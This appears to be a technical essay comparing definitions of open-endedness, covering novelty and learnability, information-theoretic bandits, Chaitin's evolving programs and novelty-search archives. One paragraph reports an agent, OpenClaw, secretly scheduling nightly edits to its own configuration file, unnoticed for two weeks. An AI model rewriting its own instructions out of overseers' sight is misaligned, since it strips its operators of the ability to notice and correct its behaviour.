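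Under this definition, whether the noisy television is open-ended depends almost entirely on who is watching. Someone who sees only "snow" finds nothing new after the first minute, while someone who compares every pixel finds new pictures for as long as any remain. A screen of 1,000 black-or-white pixels has 2^1000 possible pictures, so even this second observer would eventually run out, but if brightness varies continuously, the number of possible pictures is infinite. The switched television is open-ended for anyone who keeps finding new channels novel.

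Watching a process for a finite time can't show that it meets the definition. Sigaud and colleagues propose counting the new goals an agent discovers and extrapolating the curve. If the total levels off at a constant, the agent isn't open-ended, and if it grows even logarithmically, it is. These are hard to tell apart in practice because a logarithmic curve rises only as much between days 1,000 and 10,000 as between days 10 and 100, so it can look for a long time as if it is about to level off. Sigaud and colleagues think the main limitation of their definition is a different one, that it doesn't require the agent to get better at anything.

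### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, keep the observer but replace its judgment of novelty with a prediction error. A system produces artifacts X₁, X₂ and so on. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer has a statistical model that predicts any later artifact X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far the prediction is from the actual artifact. 𝔼 denotes the average over any randomness in the system.

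The system is *novel* to the observer if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

If the observer stops learning at any moment, then for every later artifact there will be a still later one that the observer finds harder to predict.

The system is *learnable* if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

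A system is learnable if an observer predicts a given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. The system is open-ended for that observer exactly when it is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student following the papers of a research laboratory. Later papers are always more surprising than the student could have expected, but reading the earlier ones helps the student predict them.

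They also offer a compression version, which replaces the loss with the number of bits the observer needs to write down X_T, given the artifacts it has already seen. Novelty then means that later artifacts need more bits, and learnability means that a longer history reduces the number of bits needed. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions.

Counting upwards is not open-ended for an observer who has noticed that each number is one more than the last, because that observer predicts every later number exactly and finds none harder to predict than any other. But the definition doesn't require the observer to have any minimum level of ability. Suppose another observer always expects the latest number to appear again, and its loss is the square of the error. After seeing 3, it predicts 3 for the tenth number and has a loss of 49. After seeing 5, its loss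 for the tenth number is 25. When the latest number it has seen is t, its loss for the number T is (T − t)². This rises with T and falls with t, so counting is open-ended for this observer.

The noisy television fails even for a good observer. Suppose that the brightness of a pixel varies at random around a fixed average, with variance σ², and the observer predicts the average of the t values it has seen. Its expected squared error is

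$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{t}$$

The σ² term, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance and remains however long the observer watches. The σ²/t term comes from not knowing the true average, and it shrinks with every value observed, so the television is learnable. But T does not appear on the right-hand side, so no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one. Hughes and colleagues also conclude, in words, that the noisy television can be learned but doesn't stay novel.

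The switched television fails for a different reason. Each new channel may surprise the observer, but if the channels are unrelated, watching the earlier ones doesn't help predict the next, so the system isn't learnable. This assumes that the choice of channels has no pattern at all. If a remote control picks channels at random with fixed probabilities, the observer can gradually learn those probabilities. The television then resembles a noisy television with longer programmes, and in the long run no channel is harder to predict, on average, than any other.

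The novelty condition doesn't specify how much harder to predict later artifacts must become. Expected losses of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy it without ever exceeding 1. The speeds that Sigaud and colleagues describe as a trivial case follow the same pattern.

### A random walk meets both conditions

Each television fails one condition, but a random walk, which is equally uninteresting, meets both. The calculation below applies the conditions of Hughes and colleagues directly to this textbook process and is not a published result.

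A marker starts at 0 on an endless line. At each step, a fair coin decides whether it moves one place to the right or to the left, and its position after each step is the artifact. The observer knows all this from the beginning and is scored by squared error. Its best prediction for any future position is the marker's current position, because moves to the right and left are equally likely. Writing each move as ε, which is +1 or −1, its expected loss is

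$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon_{t+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_T)^2\big] = T-t$$

Each of the T − t moves contributes a square of 1. The products of different moves average to zero, because the coin tosses are independent.

| Steps seen | Expected loss for step 20 | For step 30 | For step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| 19 | 1 | 11 | 81 |

The loss rises along every row, so the walk is novel, and it falls down every column, so the walk is learnable. By the definition, the walk is therefore infinitely open-ended. Unlike the observer of the counting numbers, this observer isn't making a mistake. It already knows everything there is to know about how the marker moves, and it learns from a longer history only where the marker is now. The learnability condition doesn't distinguish between finding a pattern and getting more recent information.

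Measuring in bits doesn't help. The position one step ahead contains 1 bit, two steps ahead 1.5 bits, three steps about 1.8 and four about 2.0, and the amount keeps rising. Listing the moves instead of the positions does change the verdict, because the moves are a series of coin tosses, which fails the novelty condition like the noisy television. Anyone who has one list can work out the other, so whether the process is open-ended depends on which description the observer is trying to predict.

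The table below compares the definitions on all four processes.

| Process | Adams and colleagues | Sigaud and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting upwards | Fails, because one fixed rule produces it | Passes if each number counts as new | Fails once the observer knows the rule |
| Noisy television | Passes if the noise counts as environment | Depends on which pictures count as new | Fails on novelty |
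| Switched television | Passes if the switching counts as environment | Passes if new channels keep seeming new | Fails on learnability |
| Random walk | Passes on a finite ring of places | Passes if each new position counts as new | Passes with squared error on positions |

An extra condition could exclude the random walk by subtracting the part of the loss that comes from chance. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting an estimate of this part in practice, because a program that seeks surprise can otherwise get stuck observing noise. All of the walk's loss comes from chance, since even an ideal predictor would have a loss of T − t. Subtracting that loss leaves zero everywhere, so the walk is then neither novel nor learnable.

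This isn't enough to exclude a slightly different walk. Suppose each move consists of a constant drift plus random noise with variance 1, and the observer has to estimate the drift from the average move so far. Its expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = (T-t) + \frac{(T-t)^2}{t}$$

Subtracting T − t, the part due to chance, leaves an excess of (T − t)²/t. After 10 steps, the excess is 10 for step 20 and 40 for step 30. After 20 steps, the excess for step 30 has fallen to 5. The excess rises with T and falls with t, so the drifting walk still meets both conditions, even though there is only one number to learn about it.

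A stronger condition would compare predictions made at a fixed distance. For predictions ten steps ahead, the excess loss in the drifting walk is 100/t, which shrinks towards zero as the observer's predictions approach those of the ideal predictor. The condition could require that the observer never permanently catches up, because the process keeps producing structure the observer has not yet learned. That would exclude both walks and the noisy television, but it requires deciding what counts as the ideal predictor. Computer simulations usually generate their "random" numbers with a deterministic formula. A predictor that used the formula would make no errors, so all of the observer's loss would count as excess, and the simulated walk would qualify again. Comparing the observer with the best predictor of similar computing power would avoid this, but someone would have to choose that level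 of power.

Hughes and colleagues also mention a version of learnability in which seeing more artifacts must be unlikely to make a prediction worse. If this applies to single runs, it excludes the random walk as well. Half the time, the marker is back where it started after two steps, so a prediction of that position made at the start is perfect and one made after the first step is off by 1. But this version would also exclude many other processes in which chance plays a large part, and biological evolution may well be among them.

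### Systems trained to win

Hughes and colleagues classify AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players, as open-ended. Its artifacts are the successive policies, or complete ways of playing, that it produces during training. Human experts find these policies novel because they win with moves that a professional would be unlikely to play. Experts can also learn from them, since people who study the program's games improve. Further training still produces policies that beat players who have learned from the earlier ones.

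AlphaGo's designers trained it to win, so the definition allows an open-ended system to have a clear objective. It concerns only the sequence of artifacts and how well an observer can predict it, regardless of how the system selects what to keep. However, the classification of AlphaGo rests on a verbal argument, not on measurements of an observer's prediction error across its policies.

Winning also differs from reaching the exit of a maze, because in self-play the program plays against itself, so the standard rises as it improves. Hughes and colleagues describe a contrasting case, a system whose objective is to pass a Turing test by being indistinguishable from a human in conversation. That objective is a destination, and once the system had reached it, it would not need to produce anything new.

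Even Go has an end point in principle, because perfect play exists. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle that knows the perfect strategy and predicts only how well each policy will do against it, so it never finds a policy novel. An average player finds the policies surprising earlier in training, but at some point they become too strange to learn from. AlphaGo is therefore open-ended for experts, who are good enough to learn from it but far from perfect. A system can qualify as open-ended without having explored its game thoroughly. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of the later program AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn.

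Hughes and colleagues say a system can be open-ended up to a time horizon τ, or infinitely open-ended if it qualifies for every horizon. Their example of temporary open-endedness is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. The training prioritizes tasks from which the agent can learn most, and a person following its progress sees it acquire one new ability after another. The novelty begins to level off after about a month of training. If the later, harder-to-predict artifact also has to appear before the horizon, the novelty condition can't hold exactly, because no artifact follows the last one. "Open-ended for about a month" then has to mean, more loosely, that new artifacts kept surprising the observer until then.

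AdA's limit came from the size of its neural network and the variety of its tasks, not from having a goal. It generalised further with a larger network and more tasks. Hughes and colleagues expect POET, a system that invents obstacle courses along with agents to cross them, to level off for a similar reason once its agents can solve every course it can generate.

In 2024 they classified foundation models, the large models behind systems such as chatbots, as not open-ended for any observer able to model their training data. Developers typically train such a model on a fixed dataset. If the dataset's patterns can be learned, the observer will eventually learn them, and the remaining unpredictability resembles that of the noisy television. They qualified this at the time, noting that developers retrain models on new data and that a model's output depends on its context, which could in principle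 supply something new indefinitely.

Since then, developers have increasingly built models into agents that have memory, use tools and can change their own instructions. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that one such agent, OpenClaw, scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. The change in its behaviour went unnoticed for two weeks. The argument from a fixed dataset doesn't apply to such an agent, because its input and instructions keep changing. This doesn't show that the agent is open-ended, since it could rewrite its instructions every night and still become repetitive. The paper says that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and it places current agents somewhere between static models and open-ended ones.

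They adopt the definition of Hughes and colleagues, but they also describe open-ended AI as lacking a fixed, explicitly specified objective. AlphaGo shows that this description doesn't follow from the definition. Anyone who wants open-endedness to exclude objectives has to add that as a separate condition, and then say whether a rule such as "beat the current version of yourself" counts as an objective.

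### Who decides what is interesting

The word "interesting" doesn't appear in the two conditions. Hughes and colleagues say the observer's loss function represents interestingness, because the interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer has decided are useful to learn. The student reading the laboratory's papers may ignore the font and pay close attention to a new method. If the loss measured errors in predicting fonts, the same papers could seem repetitive to the student.

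The observer must choose the loss function without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, as Hughes and colleagues point out, an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent a novel and learnable sequence, and credit the system with it. The definition therefore depends on a value judgment, made before the process starts, about what deserves to be predicted. Designers of novelty search make a similar choice when they select a behaviour space, but their choice affects what the search keeps, whereas an outside observer's loss function does not affect the process.

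The observer's abilities matter as well as its interests. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them new and can learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft understands them but finds nothing new. Memory matters too. A person who reads more and more difficult Wikipedia articles may eventually forget what a derivative is, and then have more trouble with an article on the chain rule. At that point, a longer history of articles no longer helps the reader predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers because they want systems whose artifacts are valuable to people.

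This raises the worry that nobody can make an objective claim about whether a system is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues associate this worry with a 2016 talk by Stanley and Soros on the role of subjectivity in evaluating open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes measurable once the observer is fixed. The answer may differ between observers, but for each observer it is a matter of fact. For example, experimenters can test how well a particular group of Go players predicts successive policies, and theorists can prove results about a particular learning algorithm.

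This reply answers the question "open-ended for whom?" but leaves open whose answer should count. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree on which systems are open-ended, if "reasonable" means that their predictions come to approximate Solomonoff induction. This is an idealised method of prediction that considers every pattern a computer could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones.

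A shared method of prediction can settle disagreements about what will happen, but not about which features are worth predicting. Two observers of the random walk can agree about every probability, yet the walk is open-ended for the one who wants to predict positions and not for the one who wants to predict moves.

An observer can also be part of the system. Hughes and colleagues call it a "proxy observer" when the system uses its judgements to improve itself, as AlphaGo does when it plays against its own policy and learns from the result. If a system uses such judgements to decide which artifacts to keep, novelty and learnability become its selection criterion, and a critic can again ask whether that is an objective. Hughes and colleagues leave it to future research whether anyone can optimise for open-endedness directly.

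## Definitions that keep an objective but have no end point

A process can have a fixed objective but no end point. In a contest to name the largest whole number, for example, an entry's score is always its size, and anyone can beat an entry by adding 1 to it. This alone hardly makes the contest open-ended, since a player can keep adding 1 without learning or inventing anything. A definition that keeps the objective has to distinguish this kind of progress from progress that keeps requiring something new.

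Yifan Zhu and Benjamin Van Roy propose such a definition in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (June 2026). They measure how much an agent must find out about its environment to do better. They object to defining open-endedness by novelty and learnability because those conditions don't show whether an agent is improving. An agent could keep producing new and partly predictable ways of acting without collecting information that raises its performance. The random walk is an extreme case, since it meets both conditions when the observer predicts positions, but the marker doesn't get better at anything.

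### The information that a reward requires

Zhu and Van Roy work with bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". An agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, like a gambler choosing among machines with different, unknown payouts. The average reward for each action depends on facts about the environment, written θ, that the agent doesn't know at the start, and individual rewards usually vary randomly around that average. The agent can learn from earlier rewards, but its actions don't change the environment.

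The *bit-equivalent* of a reward level ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn ρ on average:

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\ge\,\rho} \mathbb{I}(\theta; A)$$

Here r̄_θ(A) is the average reward for action A, and the mutual information 𝕀(θ; A) measures how closely the choice of action reflects the facts. The formula gives the smallest mutual information among all ways of choosing an action that earn at least ρ on average.

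Suppose one of two machines pays 1 and the other pays nothing, and either is equally likely to be the good one. A blind choice earns 0.5 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 0.5 is zero. Earning 1 every time takes 1 bit, enough to name the right machine. Earning 0.75 takes only about 0.19 bits, the information in a tip that is right three times out of four. Multiplying the payouts by a million would change none of these amounts. (Zhu and Van Roy actually count in nats, which come from natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

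To judge an agent over T steps, they convert its expected reward at each step into a bit-equivalent and take the average. If b₁ is the bit-equivalent for the first step, b₂ for the second and so on, the average is

$$\frac{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_T}{T}$$

An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. The number contest does not meet this definition, because if action n always gives a reward of n and the agent knows this from the start, its rewards can rise forever without requiring any information.

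The verdict still depends on what the agent's designer knows, because θ stands for what the designer doesn't know before the run. If the designer already knew everything about an environment, every reward would have a bit-equivalent of zero.

### Problems that run out of useful information

No environment with a finite number of actions is open-ended. Naming one of |𝒜| actions takes at most log |𝒜| nats, so no reward can require more than that. With 1,024 machines to choose from, the limit is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits.

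An agent can collect far more information than this without being able to use it. Suppose each of the 1,024 machines always pays the same amount, between 0 and 1. One pull then reveals a number with infinitely many decimal places, which counts as infinite information, but most of the digits are useless for choosing a machine. The bit-equivalent counts only the information needed to reach a given level of reward.

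An environment with infinitely many machines isn't open-ended either if their average payouts are independent draws from one distribution. After T pulls, the agent has tried at most T machines, and naming the best of them takes at most log T nats. That is 6.9 nats after a thousand pulls and 13.8 after a million, which is much slower than growth in proportion to T. This limit holds even if the payouts have no upper bound, so unbounded reward doesn't make an environment open-ended. The usual models of smooth reward functions, in which similar actions have similar rewards, are also not open-ended, because the average information per trial shrinks towards zero.

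In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) had already described an environment with unbounded rewards, where an agent can always make rewards accumulate faster by exploring further. Even an optimal agent never stops exploring in this environment. The 2026 definition emphasizes the information each improvement requires, and Zhu and Van Roy needed a new environment to show that the definition can be met.

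### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy's *insatiable linear bandit* has an infinite row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. An action turns on any finite set of switches, and the reward is the sum of their values plus noise.

Turning on a switch blindly loses 1 on average. About 16% of the switches have a positive value, however, and those are worth about 0.53 on average. An agent that knows a switch's value can turn it on if the value is positive and leave it off otherwise. Each known switch then adds

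$$\eta = \phi(1) - \Phi(-1) \approx 0.242 - 0.159 = 0.083$$

to the expected reward, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−1) is the area under it to the left of −1. An expected reward of 1 takes about 12 known switches. The agent needs only the sign of each value, which carries about 0.44 nats.

| Known switches | Expected reward | Information used, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.44 |
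| 12 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 120 | 10 | 52 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 525 |

A cleverer rule might need less information, but Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward takes at least 2 nats. Suppose an agent turns on x switches on average and uses I nats to choose them. Blind choices would lose x, and the information can add at most √(2Ix). The expected reward is therefore at most

$$-x + \sqrt{2Ix} \;\le\; \frac{I}{2}$$

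with the highest value at x = I/2. The information I must be at least twice the reward.

The switches differ from the independent slot machines because different actions can include the same switch. An agent that learns the value of one switch learns something about every action that includes it, and it can benefit from this in all its later choices.

The mean reward is an objective function because earlier actions don't affect it. But no action maximizes it, because any finite set of switches leaves out infinitely many others with positive values.

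Some standard methods therefore fail. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws one guess about the environment from its current beliefs and acts as if that guess were true. Here, every guess gives positive values to infinitely many untried switches, and the rules don't allow the agent to turn them all on. Limiting the agent to the first M switches lets it act on its guess, but then it has only 2^M actions, and its bit-equivalent can never exceed M log 2.

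Zhu and Van Roy solve this by increasing the limit as time passes. They divide the run into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps, and in each period the agent uses a number of switches proportional to the period's length. The expected total reward then grows at least as fast as T², so the average reward per step grows in proportion to T. Since each unit of reward requires at least 2 nats, the average bit-equivalent also grows in proportion to T. They also prove that no agent can exceed this linear rate. The designer still has to choose the schedule in advance, which they think may make the method fragile in practice.

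### A ceiling that no action reaches

Open-endedness in this sense doesn't require unbounded reward either. In the *insatiable logistic bandit*, the switches have the same hidden values, but a function converts their sum x into an average reward between 0 and 1:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of 5 gives 0.993, but no finite sum gives 1. Zhu and Van Roy show that an average reward of ρ requires at least 2 log(1/(1−ρ)) − 2 log 2 nats. The minimum is 3.2 nats for a reward of 0.9, 7.8 for 0.99 and 12.4 for 0.999, rising by 4.6 nats with each additional 9.

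The proof uses a simple agent in a version without noise. The agent tries one new switch at each step and keeps the switches with positive values. Its distance from the ceiling shrinks at least exponentially, so the information its reward requires grows in proportion to time.

Rewards of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 resemble the ever higher target speeds of the machine that Sigaud and colleagues treat as a trivial case of endless novelty. The bit-equivalent would distinguish the two cases if reaching each new speed only required turning a dial further, with nothing to learn. But it doesn't measure whether the last thousandth of a reward is worth having. An agent at 0.999 may have nothing of practical value left to learn, even though its environment still counts as open-ended.

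An experimenter could decide to stop at 0.999, or at a reward of 100 in the linear version. This would give either bandit a destination without changing its objective function. A person can therefore add a destination to an objective or leave it out.

The proofs rely on an infinite supply of switches, but every physical machine has a finite number. Go would fail in the same way if each fixed way of playing counted as one action, because there are finitely many of them. AlphaGo would then not qualify, although it is open-ended for human experts under the definition by novelty and learnability. The limit on its bit-equivalent would be too large for any training run to approach, so the failure is weak evidence about what a real program will do, even over a century. Zhu and Van Roy claim only to have defined open-endedness for bandits. Their definition does not yet cover environments that change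 over time or in response to the agent.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies more widely but requires less. It treats every agent as searching among policies and calls a problem continual if the best agents never stop searching. The problem still has a reward to maximise. As Sheth and colleagues point out, whether a problem qualifies depends on which policies and which learning rule one allows. An agent that keeps learning how large its adjustments should be, so that they never shrink to zero, counts as a continual learner because it never settles on one policy. It needn't improve, though. For example, a weather forecaster in a drifting climate has to keep learning just to stay as accurate as last year.

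### Programs that name larger and larger numbers

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, turned the number contest into a model of evolution. The model in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) has one organism at a time, a computer program whose fitness is the number it outputs. A mutation is a program that takes the organism as input and produces a new one, and a mutation n bits long has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The new organism replaces the old one only if it outputs a larger number. Chaitin calls this field metabiology and, in the magazine *Inference*, describes it as programming without a programmer.

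A mutation that adds 1 always succeeds, so endless improvement is easy here too. Chaitin therefore measures progress against the Busy Beaver function BB(N), the largest number that a program of at most N bits can output. This function eventually outgrows every function that a computer can calculate, so adding 1, doubling or any other fixed recipe falls hopelessly behind it. He estimates how many mutations evolution has to try before it reaches BB(N):

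| How mutations arise | Tries needed, roughly | For N = 20, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, starting afresh each time | 2^N | 1,048,576 |
| At random, building on earlier successes | N² | 400 |
| By hand, in the right order | N | 20 |

The proof uses the halting probability Ω, the chance that a randomly generated program eventually stops. The organism stores a number below Ω. It lists programs that stop, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches the stored number, and outputs how many programs it listed. The list gets longer as the stored number gets closer to Ω.

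Useful mutations add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the stored number. If the result is still below Ω, the organism's output rises. If it is above Ω, the total never reaches it, so the program runs forever and selection rejects the mutation. Trying these mutations in order determines the binary digits of Ω one by one, much as a person weighs an object by adding smaller and smaller weights. Random mutations often arrive in the wrong order, but this does no harm because the organism keeps whatever progress it has made. The mutation for the k-th digit appears slightly less than once every k tries on average, so waiting for the first N in order takes roughly 1 + 2 + … + N tries, which grows as N².

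No computer can run this model as it stands, because selection depends on whether a program will ever stop, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the answer. He considers using the oracle acceptable for comparing organisms but questionable for weeding out mutations that would never finish, and he calls the theory at best a sketch. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) applies his ideas to synthetic and biological examples, as a first step towards testing them.

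Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, use Chaitin's model to illustrate a definition based on complexity. In their basic version, a system is open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. One of their measures of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the state. By that measure, a program that simply lists all strings of 0s and 1s counts as open-ended, because longer strings mostly need longer programs.

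Their stronger version also forbids large drops in complexity. The listing program fails it because it eventually prints a 1 followed by a million 0s, which a very short program can produce. For three measures that assign low complexity to random strings, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that a computable system can meet the stronger version only if no algorithm can list the times at which the system is adapted to its environment. If an algorithm could list them, a fixed rule plus the position in the list would describe each adapted state. The rule would contain all the structure, so complexity could not keep growing as the definition requires. A variant of Chaitin's model meets the stronger version with one unchanging goal, but only by using the oracle.

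### Agents that set their own goals

A designer can also let the agent set its own goals. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues use *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", to describe agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. According to *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), such an agent has a method for picking a goal at the start of each training episode, a policy that takes the goal into account, and its own reward function for judging success. In the corridor, a robot might choose to stop at 3, reward itself for ending close to 3, and choose 7 for the next episode.

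Sigaud and colleagues want agents to set their own goals because reward functions can't be supplied in advance when nobody can anticipate the tasks an agent will face. They see self-set goals as an important means to open-endedness, but they don't equate the two.

An agent that chooses its own goals can still run out of them. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes agents that progress from easier goals to harder ones until they have mastered every achievable skill. If the corridor robot can distinguish only ten stopping places, it will have nothing left to learn after ten goals, even if nobody specified that end point.

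Language models make it easier to generate goals that no designer has listed. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent built from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, that can store information between runs and read its own source code. Before starting work, the agent writes down a goal. If the user has given it a task, it may refine or replace that task, and if not, it proposes one. It does this because its designers instructed it to, and that instruction stays the same even though the goals can change from run to run.

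*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter condition. It requires an open-ended agent to be able to change the variables and distinctions that determine what will be relevant to it, without losing its continuity as an organised system. An agent that only chooses among available actions or adjusts its own settings is merely adaptive. The agent in the insatiable bandit doesn't meet this condition because it only ever considers switches.

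However, that agent keeps improving forever under one fixed objective, so an agent can avoid an end point without revising its goals. Revising them also doesn't guarantee that the agent learns anything. If the revisions follow a fixed rule, that rule is a selection criterion for goals, and the critic who called novelty an objective can call the rule one too. If the agent can also revise the rule, a definition still has to specify how a worthwhile revision differs from a random one.

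### Improvement without variety

A researcher in artificial life could object that bit-equivalents and Busy Beaver numbers measure endless improvement, which isn't what the field meant by open-endedness. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues cite an informal description of evolution in which "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms and interactions continue to appear". That description doesn't require later organisms to be better at anything, and neither does the definition by Sigaud and colleagues.

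The examples support this. In the insatiable bandit, the thousandth switch is the same kind of thing as the first. The organisms in Chaitin's original proof consist of unchanging code and a growing string of digits, so, as he points out, he can't show that structure like that of living things will develop. He therefore added a model in which the organisms are programs for functions, and faster-growing functions count as fitter. The programs are written in a simple language that makes their structure visible, and he proves that their loops become nested ever more deeply. But the mutation in his proof always wraps one more loop around a standard function. Doubling becomes raising 2 to a power, which becomes a tower of powers, and so on.

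The bit-equivalent can also miss processes that seem open-ended. If a community kept breeding new kinds of picture, none better than the last by any fixed score, the bit-equivalent would have no rising reward to measure. Zhu and Van Roy could answer that they want to understand AI systems that keep expanding their capabilities, and that variety without improvement is of little use to such systems. That justifies their measure for their purpose, but doesn't show that it captures what evolution does.

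The present definition can't cover rewards for novelty, even though such rewards would seem to combine the two ideas. A reward for novelty has to depend on what the agent has done before, and in a bandit the average reward for an action can't depend on that. Including novelty search would require extending the definition to environments with a changing state.

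## What novelty search converges to

In *The Objective of Simple Novelty Search* (2020), R. Paul Wiegand, a computer scientist at Winthrop University, analysed a simplified version of novelty search and found that it can converge, even in an unbounded space. Wiegand disputes the label "divergent", which supporters often use to mean that the algorithm keeps spreading to new behaviours and doesn't close in on an answer.

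Wiegand bases his argument on treating the whole archive as the candidate answer. Ordinary optimisation treats each artifact as a candidate and looks for the best one. By that standard, novelty search seems aimless, because its artifacts only become more different from one another. But each new entry turns one archive into another, so one can ask whether later archives are consistently better than earlier ones in some respect. Other kinds of search already work with sets. For example, an engineer who wants a car to be both cheap and fast may look for a collection of designs, none of which beats another on both counts.

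### Covers and packings

Wiegand borrows two measures of an archive from the theory of nearest-neighbour methods. An archive is an ε-cover if every point in the space is less than ε from some member. It is an ε-packing if any two members are more than 2ε apart.

In a corridor that runs from 0 to 12, pegs at 2, 6 and 10 mark where stored runs ended. Every point in the corridor is within 2 of a peg, so the pegs form a cover for any ε above 2. Neighbouring pegs are 4 apart, so they also form a packing for any ε below 2. If the pegs move to 5, 6 and 7, both measures get worse, because the ends of the corridor are 5 from the nearest peg and neighbouring pegs are only 1 apart.

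An ε-net is an archive that is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing. Its members are more than ε apart, and every place is less than ε from at least one of them. The pegs at 2, 6 and 10 form an ε-net for ε = 3.

If an archive admits a run only when it ends more than ε from every stored run, the full archive is such a net (apart from places exactly ε away), even if nobody designed it to be one. Its members are more than ε apart, and once no other run qualifies, every place is within ε of a member.

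Bowman and Grindrod grew a net of this kind from strings of sixteen 0s and 1s, accepting a new string only if it differed from every stored one in enough positions. The archive ended up with 478 of the 65,536 possible strings, and the last few were the hardest to find. They point out that a space can have many different nets. The rule also doesn't pack members especially tightly. When they required members in a flat plane to be more than 0.5 apart, circles of radius 0.25 around the members filled about 43% of the area, compared with about 91% for the densest possible arrangement.

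Novelty search usually averages the distances to several neighbours, and Bowman and Grindrod warn that this can break the packing requirement. With three neighbours and a threshold of 0.45, an exact copy of a stored artifact can enter the archive if its other two neighbours are each 0.7 away, since the average of 0, 0.7 and 0.7 is about 0.47. A bounded space still fills up, because an artifact with three stored neighbours within 0.45 can't enter.

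### Wiegand's experiment with a population

Wiegand's first version bred new artifacts directly from the archive, whereas most forms of novelty search breed from a separate population. *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* (Wiegand, 2021) added a separate population. In each generation, a few parents produce a larger number of mutated children. A child enters the archive if its average distance from its three nearest neighbours there is more than 0.45. The program also compares the children with one another, and the most isolated become the next parents.

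The artifacts are lists of five numbers, each of which can grow without limit. Mutation changes every number by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. Wiegand tested seven population settings, from 2 parents with 8 children to 16 parents with 32, and a version without a population. He ran each 50 times for 500 generations.

Wiegand estimated the cover by drawing random points from a large box and recording the greatest distance from any of them to the archive. He also estimated the packing, and counted a search as converged once the cover estimate stopped improving and the packing estimate exceeded it. With 2 parents and 8 children, the cover estimate levelled off while the packing estimate kept rising. Wiegand interprets this as the archive continuing to fill in its interior without reaching anything new.

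All seven population settings converged within 500 generations. The version without a population did not, so Wiegand used a regression to estimate when its curves would have crossed. That estimate was later than the convergence of any population setting. He suggests that a population can drift away from the outer edge of the archive, where new territory begins. Breeding from the archive keeps that edge represented, but becomes less efficient as the archive grows because more parents come from the crowded interior.

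The packing estimate creates a problem for Wiegand's interpretation. By definition, packing depends on the two closest members, but the paper describes its estimate as half the largest distance between any two members. Wiegand says he took this estimate from his earlier study. The table shows how the two figures change when a run joins the pegs at 2, 6 and 10.

| Stored runs | Farthest any place is from a run | Half the smallest distance between runs | Half the largest distance between runs |
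|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, 6, 10, 12 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Adding members can never increase the smallest distance, so a rising curve can't show packing as Wiegand defines it. The largest distance can rise, but only when a new member falls outside the region the archive already surrounds. Unless the paper misdescribes the estimate, the rising curve means the archive was still spreading outward, which contradicts the claim that it was only filling in.

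The cover figures are also puzzling, because the paper describes a box in which each of the five numbers runs from −50 to 50, yet the plotted distances are around 1. Bringing every place in that box within even 1.25 of a stored artifact would take more than 600 million artifacts, and the setting in the plot produces only 4,000 children in 500 generations. Wiegand must have used a smaller box or rescaled the distances. This matters because any finite archive in an unbounded space leaves some places arbitrarily far from every stored artifact, so "cover" has no meaning there until someone chooses a box.

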